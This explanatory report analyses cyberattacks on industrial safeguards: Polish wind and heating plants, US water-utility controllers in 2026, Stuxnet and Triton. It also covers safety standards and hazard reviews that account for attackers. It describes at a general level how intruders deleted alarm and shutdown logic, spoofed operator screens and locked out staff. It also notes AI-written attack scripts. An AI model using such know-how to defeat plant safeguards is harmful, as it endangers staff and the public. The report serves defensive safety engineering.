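CERT Polska could follow this route only because the router ran an old version of its software, which kept its event log through a factory reset. The router's log, the mobile operator's records and the plant's network traffic show matching times, which is strong evidence of an intrusion. The investigators had to rely more on the staff's account to determine what the attackers did to the controllers. The analysis took over three months.

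CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that reached industrial equipment through a private cellular network. Companies it surveyed commonly had the same open configuration. It recommends that companies block devices on these networks from contacting one another and trust the networks no more than they trust the internet.

### Who was responsible

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group they belonged to. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB). The group was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by it before.

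ESET instead attributes the wiper to the military intelligence group Sandworm, with medium confidence. Its reasons are that the wiper resembles one Sandworm used in Ukraine, that the attackers distributed it in a similar way, and that no other group had recently used wipers against targets in the EU. Dragos, with moderate confidence, names Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska saw the same similarities and considered them too general to identify the author, but it did not rule out that Sandworm took part.

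Both attributions could be right. ESET did not see how the attackers first got in, and suggests that another group may have gained access and handed it to Sandworm, as one did in Ukraine in 2025. But a simple handover is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's evidence, because the matching infrastructure includes connections that the attackers used to deploy the wiper. In its January report, CERT Polska also concluded that a single actor carried out all the attacks.

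In July 2026 the British government and EU member states blamed Centre 16 for the attacks. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accuses it of sabotaging multiple "combined heating and power plants" in Poland. However, when CERT Polska described the attack on the smaller plant a month later, it did not attribute that attack to anyone. The governments' statements support CERT Polska's view but do not give the evidence for it. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied conducting such operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

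How we interpret the limited damage depends on who the attackers were. Dragos considers the operation rushed and opportunistic, partly because Electrum has the skills to do more and would have needed time to adapt its tools to each site. If the attackers were Static Tundra, which has no known history of sabotage, the limited damage may reflect inexperience as much as haste. The preparation was also not especially short, since the attackers were changing settings on one farm's operator screen by 8 December, three weeks before they erased it.

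## The 2026 attacks on controllers at US water utilities

At many American water utilities in 2026, anyone on the internet could reach the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) directly, without the firewall that the attackers in Poland had to get past at each wind farm. Some controllers still had their factory passwords. Starting in March, intruders used this kind of access at water utilities and other organisations to rewrite control programs, disable alarms and automatic shutdowns, and falsify operator screens. In late July, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and others across the country, mostly by locking staff out of the controllers. US agencies blame Iranian-affiliated hackers for the earlier campaign, but they did not officially attribute the July lockouts to anyone in the weeks that followed.

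### What the attackers changed

The FBI, CISA and four other agencies issued the first public warning on 7 April, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, the attackers had been disrupting controllers at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. They copied the controllers' programs and falsified data on operator screens, and a few victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees water-sector security, added that victims had reported wiped configurations and tampering with sensors through software.

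An update on 22 July described more serious tampering, in which the attackers copied a controller's program and then modified or deleted parts of it. The FBI and CISA found that the changes disabled "critical shutdown and alarm logic". At one victim, the attackers loaded a program with added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. It kept the existing instructions for downstream equipment, so much of the process could have continued to run as usual.

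The update also told owners of Rockwell controllers to check the reusable modules in their programs. Engineers write a module once and use it in many places, so an attacker who alters it can change many functions while the main program looks the same.

The April version did not mention alarms or shutdowns. The attackers may have gone further in the meantime, or investigators may have needed those months to compare the running programs with clean copies. The update does not name the victims or give the number that lost their alarms. It states that the changes allowed systems to enter unsafe conditions, but not whether any did.

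### Why losing an alarm is worse than losing a pump

Suppose a pump fills a storage tank and the controller switches it off when the tank is full. If the pump fails to stop, the controller sounds an alarm when the water reaches a higher level, and cuts the pump's power if the water rises further to a second level.

If an attacker stops the pump, staff can see the tank level fall, and the stored water gives them time to start the pump by hand. Deleting the alarm and the emergency cut-off causes no visible change, because the tank fills and empties normally until the ordinary control fails, perhaps months later. Staff then get no warning that they need to intervene.

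Even without an alarm, an attentive operator might notice a rising level on the screen, unless the attackers have falsified the screen too, as Stuxnet did at Natanz by replaying old readings. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) that the displays then look normal, no alert sounds, and the process can become unsafe without anyone knowing.

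In reliability engineering, a deleted alarm is a dangerous undetected failure. A yearly proof test of the whole chain from the sensor to the alarm would find it after six months on average, but a test of the sensor alone would miss it.

If an attacker disabled only the trip, the reactor in the example would have one accident a century. If the attacker also disabled the alarm, every control failure would lead to an accident unless the relief valve prevented it. The reactor would then have one accident every ten years, or a chance of about one in 60 over two months. These figures assume that the attacker does nothing more, but someone who can rewrite the control program can also cause the control failure.

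The controllers listed in the advisory are mainly general-purpose PLCs, on which one program can handle the control, the alarms and the shutdown. An intruder who changed that program could remove several layers of protection at once. Reprogramming the main controller would not have changed a separate safety instrumented system, which runs its own program, or a float switch wired directly to the pump, which has no program.

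### The wave of late July

The Minnesota attacks took place on Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July. On Monday, an operator in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, found that a pump at the treatment plant had stopped. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that crews took the plant offline and the city asked residents to use less water. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* says staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost their supply, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days.

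In Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations. They disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency to support its response but kept its services going, according to The Hacker News (2026).

On 30 July the FBI and the EPA announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The agencies' *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which stopped staff from monitoring the equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. The damage depended on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual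 operation.

| | Campaign in the advisory | Late-July wave |
|---|---|---|
| First known activity | March 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
| Victims | Water, energy and local government | Water and wastewater |
| Main method | Altering programs and operator screens | Changing passwords and network addresses |
| Alarms or shutdowns disabled | Yes | Not reported |
| Would staff notice? | Possibly not | Usually, because they lose access |
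| Officially named culprit | Iranian-affiliated hackers | None by 12 August |

At least one victim of the late-July attacks found that someone had altered its control programs at several sites. It is not publicly known whether those changes affected alarms.

The FBI and the EPA also noticed that outside contractors had supplied several victims with similar network setups, so an attacker who found a weakness at one customer could try the same approach at the next. This is a common-cause failure across towns that otherwise share no equipment. CISA (2026) warned that even well-run utilities might have cellular modems that a supplier had installed and nobody had recorded.

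### How many systems, and how much harm

CISA gave the first national figure in guidance that *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) dates to 21 August. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the guidance as saying that "over 100 internet-exposed systems" were targeted in July, commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes the figure as over 100 utilities, not systems, and adds that the attacks reached at least 12 states.

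CISA's figure may count individual installations rather than utilities, so the number of utilities could be well below 100. In the United States, a "water system" can be a whole utility, but an "internet-exposed system" can be a single installation, and Plymouth alone had 16 affected sites. CISA also counted systems that attackers targeted, some of which may not have been compromised. But the count leaves out any intrusion that nobody had noticed.

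According to SecureWorld, CISA said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. The agency's 30 July alert had mentioned boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", so that claim depends on what counts as significant. No city is known to have gone without water for long, but small utilities had to send people to operate pumps and valves that normally run automatically.

A boil-water notice is a precaution and does not show that anyone contaminated the water. Pressure inside a pipe normally keeps untreated groundwater from seeping in through cracks. If the pressure drops, groundwater can enter, so a utility may tell customers to boil their water until it is sure of the quality. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief notice after a pump station failed during the night.

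Utilities said that the attacks had not compromised water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, and officials reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water. These statements are fairly convincing for the lockouts, which staff noticed and dealt with. They are less informative about plants where someone may have altered alarm logic, because staff there would have no reason to investigate until they compared the program with a clean copy. The operators McLaughlin interviewed thought that poisoning a supply remotely would still be difficult, although one worried that a hacker could burst a pipe by varying the pressure.

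### Who was responsible

The April advisory attributes the campaign it describes to "Iranian-affiliated" hackers who wanted to cause disruption in the United States. It suggests that they had stepped up their attacks because of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which had begun on 28 February. The advisory also describes a similar campaign that began in November 2023, in which CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, compromised at least 75 controllers, but it does not state that the same group was responsible for both.

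The evidence about who was behind the late-July wave was weaker at first. Neither federal alert of 30 July named a culprit. US intelligence officials said that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but their agencies had not reached a definite conclusion. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence about Minnesota. President Trump dismissed the suggestion that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's government.

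By 12 August the US government had not officially attributed the attacks, and no Iranian group had claimed them. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to the Revolutionary Guards. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects.

On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published further evidence in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), which identifies CyberAv3ngers as the group behind a campaign against controllers exposed to the internet. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. Its targets included water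 and energy organisations in Britain and the United States. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that the group had gone from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to targeting equipment from several.

Some of the server leases began more than two years before the April advisory, so the group was preparing long before the war. The agencies could still be right that the hostilities led to the escalation, since the group may have developed its capabilities in advance and used them once fighting started. The findings strengthen the case that CyberAv3ngers carried out the campaign described in the advisory. They also make the group a more likely suspect for the July lockouts, but many people could have changed a password on an exposed controller. Records of connections from the group's servers to the Minnesota controllers would be much stronger evidence.

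### How much skill the attacks took

In 2026 the attackers rented servers, installed the programming software that manufacturers sell to engineers, and opened connections that the controllers accepted. Unit 42 found that the attackers needed no custom malware, and that their connections could be mistaken for authorised engineering work. Stuxnet and Triton, by contrast, both exploited flaws unknown to the manufacturers and required detailed knowledge of the target's equipment.

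Copying the control program also saved the attackers much of the research. The program contains the plant's operating limits, alarms and shutdown conditions, so an intruder who can read it learns what to disable. This fits Langner's view that attacks on ordinary plants would not need Stuxnet's resources.

Some of the work still took engineering knowledge. Whoever overrode the safe limits at one victim while keeping the downstream functions must have understood the controller's program reasonably well. But changing a password takes almost no engineering knowledge, and an analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, described the July tactics as unsophisticated. These simpler methods have also achieved less so far, with no publicly known result comparable to the loss of centrifuges at Natanz.

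Water utilities were easy targets partly because of how the sector is run. The United States has about 151,000 water plants, many of them small, and only about 420 take part in WaterISAC. Contractors often set up the controllers and leave default passwords in place. In 2023 the EPA tried to require cybersecurity audits but withdrew the requirement after three states and some industry groups sued.

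The agencies' main advice is to take controllers off the internet. They also tell owners to keep the physical switch on a controller in the "run" position, a precaution that staff at the Saudi plant had neglected. Owners should check the program first, because the switch protects whatever program the controller contains, including a malicious one. The agencies also suggest putting cellular modems on a private network. The Polish attackers reached a heating plant through such a network, so this helps only if the network also stops its devices from contacting one another.

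### AI-written scripts

In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers. NSA and CISA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) does not link the attackers to Iran or any other country. The scripts combined public information about known weaknesses with freely available software for communicating with the controllers. They were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets included safety controllers, the kind of device the Triton group attacked in 2017.

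The agencies judged that the attackers were mainly exploring their targets and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption. The advisory describes possible harm, including interference with emergency shutdowns, but reports no case in which a script caused any such harm.

According to the agencies, AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time that such tools require. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible because the ingredients were already public and the remaining work was largely programming. The claim applies less to the harder task of deciding what to change in a particular plant. Dana Simberkoff, a risk officer at the software company AvePoint, told SecureWorld that AI makes the problem more urgent but that "the vulnerabilities were already there". A script can find and attack an exposed controller faster than a person can, but only if the controller is reachable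 from the internet.

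## What the attacks have in common and where they differ

The seven cases involve very different equipment, from a single generator to the controllers of dozens of water utilities. Each case breaks at least one of the four assumptions of the random-fault model. For each case, the table lists the assumption whose failure mattered most.

| Case | Target | Method | Assumption that failed | Physical result | How it came to light |
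|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, 2007 | Generator, through its breaker | Misused the breaker; dispute over whether testers disabled a check | Failures do not seek out the worst moment | Wrecked engine | Staged test; the press obtained the video |
| Stuxnet, 2007 to 2010 | Centrifuge protection and speed controllers | Spoofed and reprogrammed | Hazard and protection fail independently | Probably hundreds of broken centrifuges | An antivirus company found the later version |
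| False data injection, 2009 | Bad-data detection in power grids | Spoofed | Meters err independently | None (mathematics and simulations) | Researchers published it |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Breakers and protective relays | Opened breakers; failed to disable relays | Failures do not seek out the worst moment | Blackout of about an hour | The outage, then analysis of the malware |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers | Reprogrammed | Channels fail independently | Two plant trips | The second trip |
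| Poland, 2025 | Substation devices and turbine controllers | Disabled | Sites fail independently | Ruined control devices; brief turbine stoppage | Lost contact with the farms; a national inquiry for the turbine |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Controllers, alarms and shutdowns | Reprogrammed, spoofed or locked | Tests and diagnostics reveal faults | Some flooding and loss of pressure | Staff lost access; federal agencies reported altered programs |

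The table leaves out the assumption that past failure rates predict future ones, because that assumption failed in every case. Data on worn valves and drifting sensors can't be used to estimate how often a government will decide to sabotage a plant.

An attack's method affects how long it stays hidden, because staff usually notice a disabled device sooner than an altered program or a spoofed reading.

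The cases also differ in what the safeguard did once an attacker controlled it. In Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, the attackers tried to remove protection, which harms nobody until a dangerous condition arises. In Idaho and in Stuxnet's valve attack, the protective equipment did the damage. An engineer who considers only a safeguard's failure to act will miss this second kind of harm.

### The reactor example with an attacker

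If only random faults occur, the reactor with three voting pressure channels has about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, or one every 350,000 years. An attacker who controls both the normal control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) can make the control system, the alarm and the trip fail together. The accident rate then depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed.

Suppose that attackers make one attempt per 1,000 plant-years, so that a country with 1,000 such plants sees one a year. Suppose also that one attempt in ten succeeds in raising the pressure with the alarm and the trip both out of action:

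0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years, about 35 times the random-fault figure. Both rates are invented because nobody has the data to estimate them, but the example helps identify useful improvements.

| Pressure channels | Accidents a year from random faults | From attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three voting channels, β = 15% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
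| Three voting channels, β = 5% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hardware that never fails | 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

Better hardware doesn't change the attack column, which doesn't depend on the parts' failure rate, the test interval or β. Going from one channel to three is still worthwhile because it cuts the total by more than a quarter. After that, even perfect hardware would lower the total by less than 3%.

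The comparison is sensitive to the attempt rate. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the risk from attack equals the risk from worn parts at about one attempt per 35,000 plant-years. For an owner with good reason to expect fewer attempts, worn parts are the bigger concern. Attacks can also cluster, which an average rate doesn't show. Attackers in Poland damaged equipment at 30 farms in one day, so a company with many similar plants could go decades without an attack and then face several at once.

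Like the random-fault figure, this calculation leaves out the relief valve. A spring operates the valve, so an intruder cannot reprogram it, but designers size it for the surges they expect, and an attacker might produce a worse surge.

SANS, a security training organisation, described Triton in a commentary as a supporting attack, because blocking a trip does not by itself create a dangerous pressure, and asked where the accompanying attack on the normal control system was. Nobody has publicly reported finding one. However, Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reports that around 29 May 2017, days before the first trip, the intruders used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation in the plant's normal control system.

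### Why staff blamed ordinary faults

In three of the five real cases, people on site first mistook sabotage for an ordinary fault. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) draws on interviews with officials who took part in the operation against Natanz. They said intercepted communications showed that the Iranians were mystified when centrifuges began to fail in 2008. One planner had expected them to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". The officials spoke anonymously about their own success, so they may have exaggerated the confusion. But such confusion is plausible at a plant where up to a tenth of the centrifuges could break in an ordinary year.

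In Saudi Arabia, investigators of the June trip analysed the mechanics and engineering but not computer security, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). In Poland, the heating plant's owner assumed a contractor had made a mistake.

These were reasonable first guesses. Suppose a plant has two unexplained stoppages a year from ordinary causes and one from an attack every 1,000 years. Then only about one unexplained stoppage in 2,000 is an attack. If the stoppage also has an odd feature, such as a strange login, that is 20 times as common in attacks as in ordinary faults, the chance of an attack is still only about one in 100. These numbers are invented too, but with similar ones, an engineer who blames a worn part or a clumsy contractor will nearly always be right.

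Missing an attack may cost far more than looking for one. Suppose a check always finds intruders, and the chance that one is present is 1 in 2,000. The check is then worth its cost if a missed attack would cost more than 2,000 times as much. If the chance is 1 in 100, the attack only has to cost more than 100 times as much, which it easily could at a plant that handles toxic gas.

The mistake in Saudi Arabia gave the attackers two more months in the network and led to a second outage. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the revenue lost in that outage at about $938,000, which seems low for a complex of that size. Repairs based on the wrong assumption also destroyed evidence in both Saudi Arabia and Poland. According to Sanger, people at Natanz lost their jobs. When a plant records sabotage as an equipment fault, the record may also end up in the data that engineers use to estimate failure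 rates, and they will then count the sabotage as a hardware failure in their next calculation.

The Saudi plant might have been able to recognise the attack in June. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the intrusion before the August trip, 14 of them fairly easy to notice, and estimated that spotting them earlier could have cut the time needed to recognise the attack to under ten days. Analysts compiled the list knowing what had happened, and at the time each sign would have been one oddity among many. But some were hard to explain as equipment wear. Dark Reading reports that the company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a well-known password-stealing tool. It also notes that engineering teams, not security teams, are usually responsible for safety systems, so the people examining the controller may never have heard about the warning.

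Suspecting sabotage everywhere also disrupts production. Sanger reports that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 machines to search them all. International inspectors heard that Iran distrusted its instruments so much that it had posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. "They overreacted," one official said. Iran may therefore have lost some production to the search for sabotage rather than to broken rotors.

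### What kept the damage small

None of the seven cases is known to have injured anyone, and of the five real attacks, only Stuxnet is likely to have destroyed process equipment on a large scale. The attackers' mistakes partly explain this. In Kyiv the relay tool sent its messages to the wrong addresses, and in Saudi Arabia a coding error probably caused the trips. CERT Polska found that the intruders at the Polish heating plant twice failed to log in to the main firewall. They also failed to connect to one make of motor drive, most likely because they had not studied it well enough, but they still stopped the turbine.

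Sources disagree on whether Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz was also a mistake. The officials Sanger interviewed blamed a programming error, and some suspected the Israelis had introduced it. Langner considers this explanation a popular misconception. The later version was designed to copy itself between computers, and he thinks its spread could even have helped the attackers find nuclear sites they did not know about.

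Fail-safe design limited the harm in Saudi Arabia. In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, experts from Schneider Electric and the consultancy ARC Advisory Group say the controller shut down the plant as designed. Schneider made the controller and has an interest in saying so, but the record supports it. Investigator Julian Gutmanis told Dark Reading that the plant "got lucky". Both descriptions are fair, because the fail-safe worked, but it took an error by the attackers to trigger it.

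Elsewhere, people limited the harm by working by hand. Crews in Kyiv closed the breakers themselves, staff in Poland reloaded the turbine's controllers, and towns in Minnesota ran pumps manually. These cases are good evidence that an outage can be kept short when staff can see that something has stopped, but they are less reassuring about hidden changes to alarms and trips.

Five cases are also too few to show that serious accidents are unlikely. If one attempt in ten caused a serious accident, five attempts would still produce none about 59% of the time. Some of these attackers were probably not trying to cause an accident, which weakens the evidence further.

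### Gaps in the public record

A cyberattack on a German steel mill may have caused some of the worst damage of any cyberattack on industry, but almost nothing about it is public. BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014), an annual review from Germany's federal information security office, describes the case briefly. Attackers used targeted emails and deception to enter the mill's office network, then moved into the production networks. Control components or whole installations began to fail frequently, so staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. BSI judged that the attackers knew the industrial controls and the production process in detail.

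CCDCOE's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that the German government never disclosed the mill's name or the date of the attack, and that no evidence identifies the attackers. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* adds that no injuries were reported. BSI did not say whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace, and they may have broken the controls by accident while exploring the network. BSI also did not say whether a safety system was among the components that failed. The case is reasonable evidence that an intrusion can wreck heavy equipment, but it does not show which safeguard failed or why.

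German companies had no general duty to report serious incidents to BSI at the time. BSI cited a study of industrial espionage in which victims brought in outside experts or government agencies in only about a quarter of incidents, and went to the police or prosecutors in 5%. These percentages may not apply to sabotage that stops a plant, which is harder to hide than the theft of documents. But a company that has repaired its equipment still has little to gain from publicity.

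Attackers have their own reasons to stay silent. News of a failed Stuxnet-style attack on North Korea came from anonymous intelligence officials about five years after the event (Defense One, 2017). The accounts that do emerge often conflict. Sanger reports that a version of Stuxnet took out nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after the malware's discovery in the summer of 2010. Albright and colleagues used inspectors' reports to date a loss of about 1,000 to late 2009 or early 2010. Either Iran suffered two losses of similar size or one account has the wrong date. Sanger also writes that Iran removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well, so the number removed may exceed the number broken.

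Accounts of Triton conflict too. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first trip to 2 June 2017, a Friday, but Gutmanis remembers a Saturday evening.

Defenders have found other malware before attackers used it. In April 2022, four US agencies, including CISA, warned about a toolkit called PIPEDREAM in a joint advisory, *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*. According to the advisory, as quoted by ASIS International, an attacker with full access to industrial devices could move through a plant's network and disrupt critical equipment. ASIS International counted PIPEDREAM as the seventh known piece of malware aimed at industrial control systems. OODA Loop reports that it targeted devices made by Omron and Schneider Electric, and quotes Robert Lee of Dragos as calling its discovery "a huge win for defense" because nobody had yet deployed it in the target networks.

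A count of past attacks understates what attackers can do because it omits PIPEDREAM, which was never used. But because it was never used, there is only weak evidence of the damage it would have caused. The relay tool in Kyiv was also dangerous in theory, but not in practice. Security companies that publish such discoveries have a reason to stress the danger because they sell protection against it, though the government warning makes it unlikely that the claims about PIPEDREAM were only marketing.

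The attacks that become public are probably the clumsier ones. Triton was discovered because it shut down a plant, and Stuxnet because its later version spread so widely. Langner thinks the earlier version, which was better hidden, might never have been discovered without the later one. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers make mistakes. Small acts of sabotage are the most likely to be missing from the record. Investigators would spend months on a refinery explosion, though they would still have to think to look for an intruder, but a few extra broken pumps a year could be mistaken for wear.

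## How safety engineering has changed to account for attackers

In 2016, a year before intruders caused a shutdown at the Saudi plant, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) revised IEC 61511, its standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants, to cover deliberate attacks. Until then, engineers applying the standard had concentrated on random and systematic failures. In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, Cusimano and Gale (2018) warn that owners who consider only those failures may have a false sense of security, because an SIS can meet its safety integrity level and still be vulnerable to attack.

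### What the standards require

Under the 2016 edition, owners must carry out a security risk assessment of the SIS and every device connected to it. They must describe the threats, the weak points, the possible consequences and the likelihood of each, and decide what further protection the system needs. According to exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System*, the threats include intentional attacks on the hardware and the application programs. The assessment must cover the system's whole life, from design to maintenance. A second clause requires a design with "the necessary resilience" against the risks identified in the assessment.

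The standard sets no numerical target for that resilience, whereas a SIL sets a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD). It refers to three other documents for details, which by Cusimano and Gale's count total 479 pages and lack concise instructions. The IEC catalogue (IEC, 2026) still lists the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment, so the security clauses predate the first public reports on Triton.

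The more detailed rules are in IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Owners divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the communication channels between zones. They then assess each zone for risk and give it a target security level. According to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance, safety equipment belongs in a different zone from normal control equipment, and so do laptops that staff connect temporarily. Owners who cannot separate the safety equipment have to treat the whole shared zone as safety-related.

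| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, high motivation and the same knowledge |

A security level describes a kind of attacker, so no formula converts it into a SIL, although both scales run from one to four.

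Suppliers state the security level that a product can reach, and owners check after installation which level they have achieved. The achieved level can be much lower than the stated one. For example, the relays at two Polish wind farms could have been configured to disable their factory accounts, but nobody had done this.

Security measures can also create danger, for example if a login screen keeps an operator from stopping a pump. IEC 62443 therefore forbids access controls that prevent a trip or keep operators from controlling the plant. An SIS must also be able to trip while an attacker is flooding its network with traffic.

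### What remains advisory

IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, leaves most security requirements to other standards. Voting on its third edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to Genorma, the new edition's only binding requirements on malicious action apply to the hazard and risk analysis, where engineers will have to treat attacks as hazards. It refers readers to IEC 62443 for the rest, including how to resist an attack.

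Guidance on doing safety and security work together is mostly optional. The main document, from IEC (2019), is a technical report, which advises but sets no requirements. Work on a successor with requirements began in April 2025, according to *Framework for safety and security*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. A joint lifecycle document, IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), was withdrawn in January 2025.

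The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes its own technical report, which covers security in every phase of a safety instrumented system's life, according to *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (Bassett, 2025). In December 2025, ISA added a report on rating the protection of a working plant to the 62443 series (ISA, 2025).

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Sets requirements on security? |
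|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511-1 | SIS in process plants | 2016 edition, amended 2017 | Yes |
| IEC 61508-1 | Electronic safety systems in general | 2010 edition; third edition close to publication | Third edition: in the hazard and risk analysis only |
| IEC 62443-3-2 | Zones and risk assessment | 2020 edition | Yes |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | System requirements for each security level | 2013 edition | Yes |
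| IEC TR 63069 | Using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together | 2019 edition; successor in preparation | No |
| ISA-TR84.00.09 | Security through the safety lifecycle | 2024 edition | No |

Even the requirements bind an owner only where a law, regulator or contract adopts the standard, and they let the owner choose the method.

### Asking whether an intruder could disable every safeguard

Process plants already have hazard analyses, in which a team goes through the plant section by section and lists the causes, consequences and safeguards for deviations such as high pressure or reverse flow. The team does not usually consider that an attacker might disable all the safeguards at once.

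Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a method called security process hazard analysis (PHA) review, which reuses those lists. For each scenario, reviewers ask whether an attacker who controlled the plant's computers could start it, and whether the attacker could also disable every safeguard. If either answer is no, they move on. Otherwise the scenario is "hackable", and the severity of its consequences determines the target security level, unless the team adds a safeguard that an intruder cannot reach. Each zone takes the highest level that any of its scenarios requires.

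In the reactor example, a computer drives the feed valve, so an intruder could raise the pressure. The alarm is hackable because the intruder could silence it and freeze the operator screen, and the SIS trip is hackable because it depends on a program. The relief valve has no program to hack, so the scenario as a whole is not hackable and sets no minimum security level for the reactor's controls.

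Without its relief valve, the reactor would be vulnerable to a cyberattack that caused overpressure, because every remaining safeguard would depend on a microprocessor. Marszal reaches this conclusion about such a scenario in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*. The reactor's owner would then need either a security level that matched the consequences of a ruptured vessel or another safeguard that didn't depend on a microprocessor.

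The hypothetical attack rate from the earlier comparison gives an idea of how much protection the valve adds. The table assumes the valve fails on one demand in 100.

| Relief valve | Accidents a year from random faults | From attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Large enough for any surge | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large enough for ordinary surges only | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

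A large enough relief valve lowers the total a hundredfold, whereas perfect sensors and controllers would have lowered it by less than 3%. But the last row shows a weakness in the review. Hazard analyses usually consider one initial failure at a time, and designers size relief valves to handle that failure, but an intruder could open several feed valves together. Before crossing off a scenario because it has a relief valve, reviewers should check that the valve can handle the worst combination of commands.

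Someone on site can also sabotage a safeguard that received a "no" in the review, for example by wedging a valve shut. Cusimano and Gale point out that contractors and authorised users are among the likely sources of an attack.

### When a relief valve cannot help

Marszal's main example is a reactor in which a chemical feed and hydrogen react over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the beds. If a control failure cuts off that flow, the next bed heats up, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and eventually the vessel or its piping fails. The safeguards are two alarms and an SIS trip, and all three can be hacked.

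The example company's risk criteria require security level 2, which an ordinary plant can reach, if the result would be a fire that might kill one person, and level 4 if it would be a toxic cloud that could kill several people off site. Few plants could reach level 4 without difficult and expensive changes, so Marszal looks for a safeguard outside the computers. A relief valve would not stop the reaction, and a vessel rated for higher temperatures would not help because the temperature has no upper limit.

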